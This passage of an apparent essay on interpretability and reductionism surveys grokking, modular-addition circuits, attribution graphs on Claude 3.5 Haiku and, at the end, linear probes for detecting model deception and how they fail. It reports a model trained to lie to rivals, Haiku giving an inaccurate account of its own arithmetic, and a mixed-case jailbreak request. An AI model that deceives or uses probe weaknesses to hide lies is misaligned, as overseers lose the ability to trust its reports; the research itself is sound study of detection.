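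On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, each hour is 30°. The number 10 is at 300°, with cosine 0.5 and sine −0.87, and 3 is at 90°, with cosine 0 and sine 1. The first identity gives 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87, and the second gives −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These are the cosine and sine of 30°, the position of 1 o'clock. The score for the answer 1 is 0.87 × 0.87 + 0.5 × 0.5, which is 1 apart from rounding. Its neighbours 12 and 2 each score 0.87, 4 scores 0, and 7, directly opposite 1, scores −1.

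On a clock with 113 marks and k = 1, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, almost as much as the right answer. The network avoids such near-ties by adding up the scores from five clocks with different frequencies. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and an answer one too high would score about −2, because a step of one moves the hands of most of these clocks a long way.

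### Evidence from inside the network

Nanda and colleagues looked for waves in the weights. The number vectors contained only six of the 56 possible frequencies to any noticeable degree, and the later parts of the network used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Most neurons specialised in a single frequency. For 433 of the 512, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency accounted for more than 85 per cent of the variance in activation. The sum of five waves that the algorithm predicts accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the network's final scores.

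A good fit could still be a coincidence, so the researchers also used ablation, which means removing part of a computation and measuring the effect. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did not raise it. When they removed everything except the five, the loss fell by 70 per cent. They also identified ten directions in the neurons' activations, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Removing these raised the loss from 0.00000024 to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 of a network that gives all 113 answers equal probability.

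This approximation performs better than the network itself, whereas approximations usually perform worse than what they approximate, so the parts it leaves out are probably remnants that slightly hinder the network. This is strong evidence that the network uses the five frequencies to add, but weaker evidence about exactly how its neurons multiply the sines and cosines. Later researchers have challenged the account of that step.

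Nanda and colleagues also used the five frequencies to investigate the delayed jump. They computed two quantities on copies of the network saved earlier in training. Restricted loss is the loss when the scores keep only the five frequencies, so it falls as the rotation algorithm develops. Excluded loss is the loss on the training sums when the scores keep everything except those frequencies, and it stays low as long as the network relies on memorised answers.

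During the first 1,400 passes, excluded loss fell along with the ordinary training loss, so the network was memorising. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, performance on both the training and the test sums hardly changed, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. The network was starting to use rotation even for sums it had already memorised. Weight decay favours rotation because rotation solves all the sums with smaller weights. Performance on unseen sums suddenly improved between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, when weight decay removed the rest of the memorised solution. This sudden improvement never happened in the same set-up without weight decay or some similar pressure.

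So the jump in accuracy was the end of a gradual change that had been under way for about 8,000 passes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, points out a limitation of the method, which is that researchers derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training. Nanda and colleagues accept that they could not have used theirs to forecast when the jump would happen.

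### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar transformers on addition modulo 59. In some, they fixed the attention heads to give every position the same weight, whatever the input. Rotation requires multiplying quantities from one number by quantities from the other. Ordinary attention heads can do this because they multiply values by weights that also depend on the input. Fixed heads can only add the two numbers' vectors. The networks with fixed heads still learned to get every sum right.

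According to Zhong and colleagues, the networks used the point midway between the two numbers on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 10 and 3 is near the centre, in the direction 15° clockwise from 12. Doubling the angle gives 30°, which is 1 o'clock. The midpoint of 6 and 7 is near the rim at 195°, which doubles to 390°, also 1 o'clock. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre. The lines for different sums divide the disc into slices, so the researchers called this the pizza algorithm. Neurons can roughly double an angle without multiplying, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t.

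The resulting score is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The second factor is the clock algorithm's score. The first factor shrinks that score as the two numbers get closer to opposite sides of the circle. With a single circle and twelve hours, the right answers get these scores.

| Sum | Right answer | Clock score | Pizza score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 11 + 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
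| 10 + 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 10 + 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The pizza algorithm fails on the last sum, 10 + 4. The two numbers are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the clock. The midpoint of 9 and 3 is also the centre, but they add up to 12, so the midpoint alone doesn't determine the sum. With 59 numbers on the clock, no two are exactly opposite, but some nearly are.

The researchers could therefore predict which mistakes each kind of network would make if it had fewer circles. When they reduced a network with fixed attention to one circle, its accuracy dropped to 32.8 per cent, and it got every sum wrong for certain differences between the two numbers. With three circles it reached 91.4 per cent. In the network with ordinary attention, accuracy didn't depend on the difference. The complete networks made no mistakes, because the circles compensated for one another's weaknesses.

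This looks like multiple realisation, with two mechanisms behind the same behaviour, and there were probably more than two. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers in the experiments arranged the numbers in circles, and for deeper ones the share was between 6 and 12 per cent. Others arranged them along lines or looping curves, and Zhong and colleagues left open how those networks add. The pizza account was also incomplete. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) notes that Zhong and colleagues confirmed the angle-doubling step by listing the neuron layer's output for every possible input, which establishes what the layer does but not how it does it.

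Researchers now dispute whether the clock and the pizza are really different. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded two of Zhong and colleagues' networks, one of each kind, and examined all the neurons of a given frequency together. If the clock network had added the angles before its neuron layer, the neurons' inputs should have formed a circle. In both networks they formed a filled disc, as midpoints do. After repeating the analysis on hundreds of networks, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise in ordinary training.

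Their results concern the step between the circles at the start and the scores that peak at the right answer, and they leave much of the original account unchanged, including those two parts. They also have to be reconciled with Zhong and colleagues' finding that the outputs of the two kinds of network depended to very different degrees on how far apart the inputs were. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that neuron activity depends on this distance in both kinds, and that the remaining difference between them is statistically significant but very small.

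### Two explanations of one network

Researchers have disagreed even more sharply about a related task. There are 120 ways to shuffle five objects, and a network can learn to find the single shuffle that has the same effect as two shuffles done in a row. Addition modulo 113 is the same kind of problem, with rotations in place of shuffles. Mathematicians call both group operations.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks solve all such problems in the same way. Each shuffle corresponds to a matrix, a square table of numbers, and multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined shuffle. The network multiplies the matrices for its two inputs and compares the result with the matrix for every possible answer. For rotations, the matrices contain sines and cosines, so the clock algorithm is a special case. In a network trained on shuffles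 of five objects, two families of matrices accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variance in the scores. The main family, called "standard", consists of four-by-four matrices. When the researchers removed that family's directions from the neurons' activations, the loss rose from 0.0000024 to 7.55.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. They found that each neuron's inputs took only a few distinct values, which sorted the shuffles into sets called cosets. One such set contains every shuffle that puts a particular object in a particular place. A neuron might receive a total input of exactly zero whenever the combined shuffle puts the first object in the fifth place. With five objects and five places, there are 25 facts of this kind, and together they identify the shuffle. On this account, the network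 never multiplies matrices. Stander and colleagues wrote that even here it is "incredibly difficult to do interpretability research and be confident about one's conclusions".

Both teams supported their accounts with measurements and ablations, but they could still disagree, partly because some of the evidence fits both accounts. Whether an object lands in a certain place can be written, apart from a constant, as a combination of the entries in the standard matrices. A network that only kept track of places would therefore also concentrate its activity in the directions that Chughtai and colleagues found, and removing those directions would ruin its performance too.

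In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later proposed an account that covers all these cases. It starts from the Chinese remainder theorem, which allows smaller clocks to replace a large one. For example, a 12-hour clock can be replaced by a three-hour clock and a four-hour clock. Adding 10 and 3 gives 1 on both, and 1 is the only number from 0 to 11 that fits both answers. Since 113 is prime, no smaller clocks can replace a 113-hour clock exactly, but they argue that each frequency acts as an approximate smaller clock. Each frequency narrows the answer down to a set of numbers that are close together on its circle, and a handful of frequencies together leave only one number. They proved that the number of frequencies required grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and networks trained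 on many different moduli followed this pattern.

They regard clocks, pizzas and Stander's cosets as versions of this single algorithm, just as programmers can write the same search procedure with different data structures. This is plausible for addition, but for most groups it is still a conjecture. The proposal unites the earlier accounts by leaving out how each network computes its features. Whether two networks run "the same algorithm" depends on how much detail the word includes, so multiple realisation at one level of detail can disappear at a coarser one. It remains at the level of frequencies, since Chughtai and colleagues found that networks with the same design and training data learned different frequencies when they started from different random weights.

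### Eighty-five circuits for one logic gate

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the field's usual tests, applied exhaustively, could settle such disputes by leaving only one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. One can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". The network is small enough for a computer to check every possible circuit.

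Their first method looked for circuits and then interpreted them. They deleted everything outside a candidate circuit and checked whether the circuit alone still computed XOR perfectly. Eighty-five circuits passed. For each one, they looked for ways to interpret every neuron as a simple logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistent with its activations. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

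In the second method, the researchers began with an algorithm and looked for neurons that might carry out its intermediate steps. To test a candidate, they replaced the neurons' activations with those from another input and checked that the output changed as it would under the algorithm. They tried two algorithms and found 159 ways to match an algorithm's steps to neurons that passed this test perfectly, including some for each algorithm. Most of the explanations from the two methods are incompatible with one another.

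As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations from the first method rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one explanation.

These counts probably exaggerate the problem for the addition network. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from a little added noise, so a neuron has to separate only four cases and many gates will fit, whereas an account of modular addition has to fit 12,769 sums. Méloux and colleagues also found fewer explanations for networks that had to compute several gates at once, at least up to four gates. The first method also counts any circuit that works on its own, even if the whole network doesn't rely on it. But the second method avoids this objection and still failed to single out an algorithm, so passing the standard tests is weaker evidence for an explanation than it seems.

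A follow-up, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), tested every subset of particular groups of neurons in pre-trained language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. Another follow-up, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), varied seven choices an analyst must make, each within defensible limits, and found that the evidence for a circuit did not hold up across these variations. But its rival circuits were not functionally interchangeable, so in that case further tests could at least distinguish them.

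Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation needn't be unique as long as it lets people predict and control the network. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. The reply works when the explanations agree about every experiment. But if the surviving explanations disagree about an experiment that nobody has done, the reply doesn't help someone who wants to predict the result.

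### What "it adds" explains

The researchers disagree about which algorithm a network runs, but they all assume that its weights and input determine its answers, so their disputes don't bear on ontological reducibility. For example, all 45,543 interpretations of the XOR network are of the same set of weights.

Meaning reducibility comes closer to succeeding here than it did with cheques and banks. Given a list of which token stands for which number, "the network adds modulo 113" means that, for each of the 12,769 pairs of numbers, the token for their sum modulo 113 gets the highest final score. This translates the claim into statements about tokens and activations. The translation leaves out sines and midpoints, as it should, because learning that a network uses the pizza algorithm doesn't show that it isn't adding.

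The translation does need the list, though, because the weights alone don't determine whether a token stands for 1 or for 2. If a + b = c modulo 113, then 2a + 2b = 2c modulo 113. So if the researchers doubled the number attached to every token, the same network would still add perfectly. The same is true of any multiplier from 2 to 112.

Explanatory autonomy again depends on the outcome being explained. A fully trained network answers 5 when given 110 and 8 because it adds modulo 113, and 110 plus 8 is 5 modulo 113. It would give the same answer to 2 and 3, and a different one to 110 and 9. Once we know that the sum is 5, neither the particular pair nor the kind of network makes any difference to the answer, so the explanation passes Robertson's test. Adding that the network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 would be like saying that the pigeon's target was scarlet, because it would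 wrongly suggest that a network with other frequencies might have answered differently.

Saying that the network adds does not explain why a network with only one circle fails on numbers that are nearly opposite each other, or why the right answer wins by a wide margin for some pairs and a narrow one for others. It also does not explain why the network could not yet add in general after 9,000 training passes but could after 14,000. To explain that change, we have to look at the circuit that was forming inside the network and the memorised solution that was interfering with it.

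Even so, explaining the training curve doesn't require knowing the whole mechanism. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Varma and colleagues (2023) explained grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one, in which weight decay causes the more efficient circuit to win. They predicted from this that a network could also "ungrok", or go back to memorising, if trained further on too few examples, and their experiments confirmed it. Their account refers to circuits and weight sizes but not to sines or cosines, so it can be true whoever is right about the clock.

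## Arithmetic and rhyme inside a deployed language model

Researchers can't test a commercial language model on every possible input, as they can a network that only adds, because it accepts any text. But in March 2025 the AI company Anthropic published two papers that trace individual replies back through the internal steps of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model it had released in October 2024. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to arithmetic, poetry, medical diagnosis and other tasks.

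### How to make an attribution graph

Most neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things, which makes them poor units for an explanation. One likely cause is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it has to spread each concept over many of them. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the neurons' output using parts called features, which are easier to interpret. Like a neuron, a feature computes a weighted sum of the numbers in one position's vector, and it is active only if the sum passes a threshold. An active feature contributes to the output of its own layer and every later one.

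Let y be what the model's neurons add to the vector at a given layer, and let ŷ be what the features add in their place. Training adjusts the transcoder to reduce

Σ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ × (penalty on active features)

where the sum runs over the layers. The first term is small when the features imitate the neurons closely, and the second is small when few features are active at once. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at a typical position. Its normalised error was 21.7 per cent, so the imitation was far from perfect.

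Replacing the neurons with the features gives what the researchers call a replacement model. They tested one for a smaller model with 18 layers, on prompts that excluded the easiest cases, and its first choice for the next token matched the original's half the time. So when they study a single prompt, they add an error term equal to the difference between the neurons' output and the features' output. They also fix the attention heads' proportions at the values the original model used on that prompt. These corrections guarantee that the replacement gives exactly the model's output on that prompt, so the match isn't evidence that the two networks work in the same way.

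With attention fixed, the effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

effect of s on t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

The total input to t is the sum of all such effects. Suppose t is a feature for "6 + 9" that becomes active when its input exceeds 2 (the numbers here are invented). A feature for "ends in 6" has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.3, so it contributes 1.2. A feature for "ends in 9" has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5, so it contributes 1.0. An error term contributes 0.1. The total is 2.3, so t becomes active. These effects are the links in an attribution graph, whose nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the error terms and the possible outputs.

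Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of links, so the researchers keep only the nodes and links that most influence the output. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by a fifth. They then label each remaining feature by looking at the texts that activate it, and group related features by hand. In one example, a model smaller than Haiku completes an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", and three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, so the researchers treat the three features as one node. No automated method they tried could make all the groups they needed.

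The graph describes the replacement, so the researchers still have to test it on the model itself. They typically reverse the sign of a group's activations and check whether the other groups and the output change as the graph predicts. In the invented example, reversing "ends in 6" would change its contribution from 1.2 to −1.2 and lower the total to −0.1, so the feature for "6 + 9" should become inactive. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects, but they usually tried each intervention over several ranges of layers and used the range with the largest effect, which makes the test easier to pass.

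### Two paths to 95

Given "calc: 36+59=", Haiku answers 95. One path through the graph estimates the size of the sum, running from features for numbers near 36 and near 60 to a feature for sums near 92. Another path determines the last digit, running from "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" to a feature for that pair of endings, and then to "the sum ends in 5". 95 is the only number that ends in 5 and lies within five of 92. A third, medium-precision path also contributes.

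The feature for the pair of endings works like an entry in a memorised addition table. The model needs such entries because a feature's input is the sum of one part from each digit, and the feature is active only when that input is above a threshold. A single feature that read both digits directly therefore couldn't be active for every pair that adds up to 5 and inactive for all other pairs. Its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two inputs are above the threshold, at least one of the other two must be as well, so the feature would also be active for a sum of 4 or 6.

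When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed "ends in 6", Haiku confidently answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, with the last digit of 6 + 6, but Haiku answered 91. The experiments therefore support the division into paths better than they support any exact account of what happens when one path fails.

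The method partly resembles the clock algorithm. Ameisen and colleagues mention concurrent work by Kantamneni and Tegmark, who found that language models represent numbers partly by size and partly by their remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. There too, several partial answers combine to identify one number. But some of Haiku's features, such as one for sums that begin with 95, do not fit a description in terms of waves.

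The table entry for 6 and 9 is also active in texts that contain no explicit sum. In a list of scientific references, Haiku had to supply the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 36 appeared 36 years after 1959, so the year was 1995, and the feature for "6 + 9" helped produce the final 5. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for "9 + 9", Haiku's answer changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature takes part in addition generally, since a memorised answer to "36+59" would not help Haiku complete a bibliography.

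The researchers also asked Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. They drew a graph for the answer in that conversation and found the same features as before. Haiku's account is partly right, because one path does depend on 6 + 9, but the carrying does not fit. When people carry, the tens digit depends on the result for the ones, whereas suppressing Haiku's last-digit features left its estimate of the sum's size mostly intact.

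Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learns the two abilities. It learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, which describe the method taught at school. It learns to add because training adjusts its weights until its answers are right, whatever method it ends up using. Haiku's reply would therefore justify the answer, since it proves that 36 + 59 is 95, without accurately describing how the model reached it.

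### A rhyme before the line

Haiku also completed a couplet. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues expected that the model, which produces one token at a time, would improvise until it reached the last word and only then look for one that rhymed and made sense.

The researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active on the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" had activated them. The "rabbit" features then influenced the last word and, through features for comparisons, the earlier word "like". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" on the line break, Haiku wrote a different line that led up to "habit". The same change at other positions had no effect on the last word.

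"Planning" is a reasonable description because of the influence on "like". A feature that merely predicted the last word early would not affect the words before it. Haiku had two candidates for the last word, and their relative strength changed how it built the sentence.

The researchers then added features for "rabbit" or "green" to 25 other poems chosen at random, and the line ended with the added word in 70 per cent of cases. One poem, about a bot named Claude, was given the line "who tried to be helpful and green". In their wider investigation, they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems. Either Haiku does not always plan its rhymes, or the transcoder has no features for some of the words Haiku plans.

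### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, not the 35 per cent that *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (Pafla, Larson and colleagues, 2026) attributes to them. The published examples are successes, and even in these the researchers think they have described only a small fraction of the mechanism.

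Many of the failures come from holding attention fixed. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph links the earlier "Sally" to this answer but does not show that the model attended to that word because it had followed "Aunt" before. Similarly, when Haiku answers B to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows that it did so because something marked B as correct, but not how it recognised 1945 as the right year.

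Error terms cause other failures. Haiku refused when asked, in a jumble of upper and lower case letters, for a program to steal passwords. Ameisen and colleagues could see features related to refusal at the end of the prompt, but they could not trace what had activated them because almost all the nodes on the jumbled words were error terms.

The graphs also omit inactive features, although a feature's inactivity can affect the answer. Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer a question, and these are active by default. When a question mentions Michael Jordan, features for the familiar name suppress them, and Haiku names his sport. The suppressed features would not appear in a graph for this prompt. The researchers found them by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

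Even where a graph looks complete, its longer chains are less reliable than its single links. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the replacement model and the original, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean exactly the same direction), but the differences grew considerably from layer to layer.

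### Words a model is ready to say

Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and two other organisations have since replicated and extended the method, according to Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research. In July 2026 Anthropic published a different kind of study, on larger and newer models, titled *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for whatever a model can put into words, instead of tracing all the steps behind one reply.

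They began from the fact that a small change to the vector h at layer ℓ changes the final vector, from which the model computes its next token. A matrix called the Jacobian records how much each number in the final vector changes in response to each number in h. The researchers averaged this matrix over a thousand prompts, including effects on later positions in the text:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

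Multiplying h by J_ℓ and then applying the model's usual conversion from vectors to tokens gives a ranked list of words that h would, across many contexts, make the model more likely to output now or later. Each word therefore has its own direction at each layer. The researchers call the combinations of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, the J-space.

The J-space contained planned rhymes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed "The soldier marched into the night" with a line that ended in "the coming fight", and "fight" was already on the list at the start of that line. When the researchers swapped the directions for "fight" and "light", the model wrote "morning light". Intermediate results of arithmetic also appeared in the J-space. As Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list in successively later layers.

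The J-space accounts for at most a tenth of the variance in the model's activations, but some kinds of behaviour depend heavily on it. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on 90 questions with an unstated middle step, such as a country that the model must identify before it can name the capital. They estimated how the model represented each middle step, split this representation into parts inside and outside the J-space, and swapped one part at a time with the corresponding part for another middle step. Swapping the inside part redirected the answer in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the much larger outside part did so in 28 per cent, and in only 6 per cent when the researchers stopped the change from spreading back into the J-space.

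The J-space hardly mattered for other behaviour. In one experiment, Sonnet read a Spanish passage, and the researchers swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French". When asked which language the passage was in, the model now answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In Robertson's terms, the state "Spanish is in the J-space" is highly relevant to what the model reports about the language and nearly irrelevant to which language it writes.

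The directions are components, which researchers can exchange or remove, but Gurnee and colleagues' main claim is about organisation. They compare the J-space with the global workspace, a proposal in neuroscience that information becomes conscious when many processes in the brain can use it. Calling something a workspace describes its role for the rest of the system, and quite different components could play that role. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a transformer lacks several features that the theory ascribes to the brain, such as the recurrent loops that broadcast the information. Finding 21 in the J-space also doesn't show how the model added 4 and 17. Explaining that would still require something like the graph for 36 + 59.

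The study may help explain why Haiku described its own arithmetic wrongly. If a model can report only what is in its J-space, and much of its arithmetic happens elsewhere, it must base its account of that arithmetic on something else, such as what people usually say about sums. Some evidence supports this, as swapping small number words often failed to change the model's answers. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that either the model computes with small numbers outside the J-space or their directions for number words are inaccurate. They also did not study Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the connection is still a guess.

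The evidence for the J-space comes almost entirely from Anthropic's work on its own models, though it has had some outside scrutiny. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, write that Anthropic's report changed during their discussions with one of its authors, partly in response to their queries. Hugging Face's explanatory article *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

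### Explaining with groups of features

Nothing in these studies counts against ontological reducibility. Each error term is the difference between the numbers produced by the model's own neurons and those reconstructed from the researchers' features. It therefore measures what the features miss, not something the model's parts fail to account for.

Translation is harder here than for the small network, where a finite list of sums was enough. A similar list could cover Haiku's behaviour on the 10,000 prompts from "calc: 0+0=" to "calc: 99+99=". But "Haiku can add" also covers dates in bibliographies and running totals in tables, and nobody could list all the texts that require addition without using the idea of addition to choose them.

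The claim "Haiku planned to rhyme with rabbit" has the same problem. The obvious translation is that features for "rabbit" were active on the line break and influenced the words that followed. In half the poems, however, the researchers found no such features. If the transcoder missed them, Haiku may have planned those rhymes too. The claim that it planned them would then be true even though its translation into the features the researchers have would be false. The translation also uses the word "rabbit" to label a pattern of numbers, which needs a separate justification.

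As before, whether the model-level explanation is enough depends on the outcome being explained. Haiku answered 95 because it adds two-digit numbers correctly and the sum of 36 and 59 is 95. A model that carried the 1 would have given the same answer. Only the two paths explain why suppressing "ends in 6" leads to 98, or why Haiku's account of its method is wrong. In the couplet, "it was heading for rabbit" explains the choice of "like" quite well, but not completely. If the planned word made everything else about the poem irrelevant, adding the features for that word should always have produced it, but it did so in only 70 per cent of cases. Either the added features did not amount to a full plan, or the rest of the poem still mattered.

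The researchers explained the answer 95 without listing weights and activations. They replaced the neurons with features, discarded most of the features, merged many of the rest and gave the groups names such as "the sum ends in 5". The result is a description well above the individual weights and below "it adds", so the successes do not straightforwardly support Kim's explanatory reductionism, on which a model's parts explain what it does. When researchers merge three features for "digital" because only the initial D matters, they ignore detail that makes no difference, as Woodward does when he ignores the exact shade of red that the pigeon sees. If a graph still predicts the effects of interventions after such merging, that is evidence that much of the lower-level detail is irrelevant to this outcome.

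Pafla and colleagues are more sceptical. They call the labels and groups "ontological scaffolding", which people bring to the model and may then mistake for concepts they found there. Ameisen and colleagues ran into this risk when, from sample texts alone, they at first took the feature for "6 + 9" to be a feature for sums that end in 5. They noticed the mistake because they could plot the feature's activity on all 10,000 sums, but no such complete check exists for a feature that seems to stand for danger or refusal. Still, the explanation does not come entirely from people, because the label "rabbit" led to a prediction about how the line would change, and that prediction could have turned out to be false.

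The groups also depend on the prompt. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Haiku answers Austin. One of the "Texas" features it uses responds especially to law and government in Texas. Lindsey and colleagues could merge this feature with the other Texas features because the legal part of its meaning made no difference to the answer. In a question about Texan law, that part might affect the answer, and the researchers would have to regroup the features.

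## Can "the model lied" be put in terms of activations?

When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described a method that it had not used. Few people would call that a lie, because nothing suggests that Haiku had a more accurate account and withheld it. A translation of "the model lied" into statements about activations therefore has to capture whatever lying involves beyond saying something false.

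According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the traditional definition of lying is to make a statement to another person that one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it to be true. The statement need not be false. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner who thinks his comrade is staying with cousins tries to mislead his guards by telling them that the comrade is hiding in the cemetery. The comrade really is there, and the guards arrest him. On the traditional definition, the prisoner lied, although what he said was true.

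Philosophers disagree about some of the details. A stricter definition would require an assertion, which an ironic remark is not, and *Lying and Deception* notes that several philosophers no longer require an intention to deceive. A translation of the traditional definition would have to supply the following:

| Part of the definition | What the translation has to supply |
|---|---|
| Belief | A condition that holds when the model believes the statement to be false |
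| Statement | Whatever makes a string of tokens say something |
| Audience | Whatever makes the model's words an address to someone |
| Intention | The difference between aiming at a false belief and merely causing one |

Someone can lie to a waxwork they have mistaken for a person, so the audience is largely a matter of what the speaker believes. But what a string of tokens says depends on how people use the words, just as Mandelbaum's cheque depended on the bank, so a translation that mentioned only activations would fail. A reductionist could repair it by adding facts about English speakers. It is harder to find something in the activations that could translate belief and intention.

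### Training a probe

The usual tool for this is a linear probe. Researchers collect a model's responses, label each one honest or deceptive, and record the activation vector, h, that the model computed at a certain layer. They then look for weights, w, and a constant, b, that make

score = w·h + b

high for the deceptive responses and low for the honest ones. This is the same weighted sum that a neuron computes, but the probe is not part of the model and does not affect what it writes.

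Researchers usually report a probe's success as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, a probe no better than chance has 0.5, and a probe near 0 ranks almost every pair the wrong way round.

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on responses to instructions either to be honest or to deceive. Jayabahu reports in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) that these probes reached AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 on strategic deception that was not in their training data.

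Later work has found weaknesses in probes of this type. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, report false alarms on honest responses, even in simple situations. Their best single probe for all kinds of deception improved on the standard one by only 0.032, while picking the best probe for each kind after seeing the results gave an improvement of 0.108. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes that scored at least 0.998 on clean data, but their scores fell sharply when the style of the text changed. Adding a variety of styles to the training data brought the average back to about 0.98, even for styles the probes had not seen, but the best single direction in activation space reached only 0.61 to 0.80.

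A probe can also do well on new subjects without having found something common to all lies. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe trained on a small model's honest answers and lies about the capitals of countries. The probe perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history, but the lies in the experiment shared a template, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise that template.

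### A probe for the truth that got everything backwards

Jayabahu studied a simpler probe, meant to detect the truth rather than deception. A prompt gives the model a secret number, 0 or 1. Someone who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for it, and training rewards the model for giving allies the right number and rivals the wrong one. Google's Gemma-2-9B learned to give rivals the wrong number every time.

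Jayabahu trained a probe to find the secret number from the activations, using only conversations with allies, and then tested it on conversations with rivals. Its AUROC was 0.006. One might conclude that the model had stopped representing the truth, or had somehow hidden it. But an ally always gets the true number, so in the probe's training data the true number and the number the model ought to give were the same. Nothing in the data could determine which of the two the probe would detect. With a rival the two numbers are opposites, so the AUROCs must add up to one:

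AUROC for the number it ought to give = 1 − AUROC for the true number

The probe got the truth almost exactly backwards, so it predicted the answer that the task required with a near-perfect AUROC of 0.994.

When Jayabahu trained another probe on conversations with both allies and rivals, the probe found the true number with an AUROC of 1.000, so the information was still in the activations. That doesn't show that the model believed anything, because the prompt contains the number and the probe may have found a copy of it. Jayabahu also did not test whether the model used this information when it answered. Telling a rival "0" when the prompt gives "1" looks like a lie, but the probe detects at most one of the things that would make it one.

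### Labelling the lies

Researchers need examples of lies to train or test a deception probe. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers do not yet have the right ones. Chughtai also co-wrote the study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, and the criticism covers some of the tests in that study. The criticism concerns strategic deception, systematically trying to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome.

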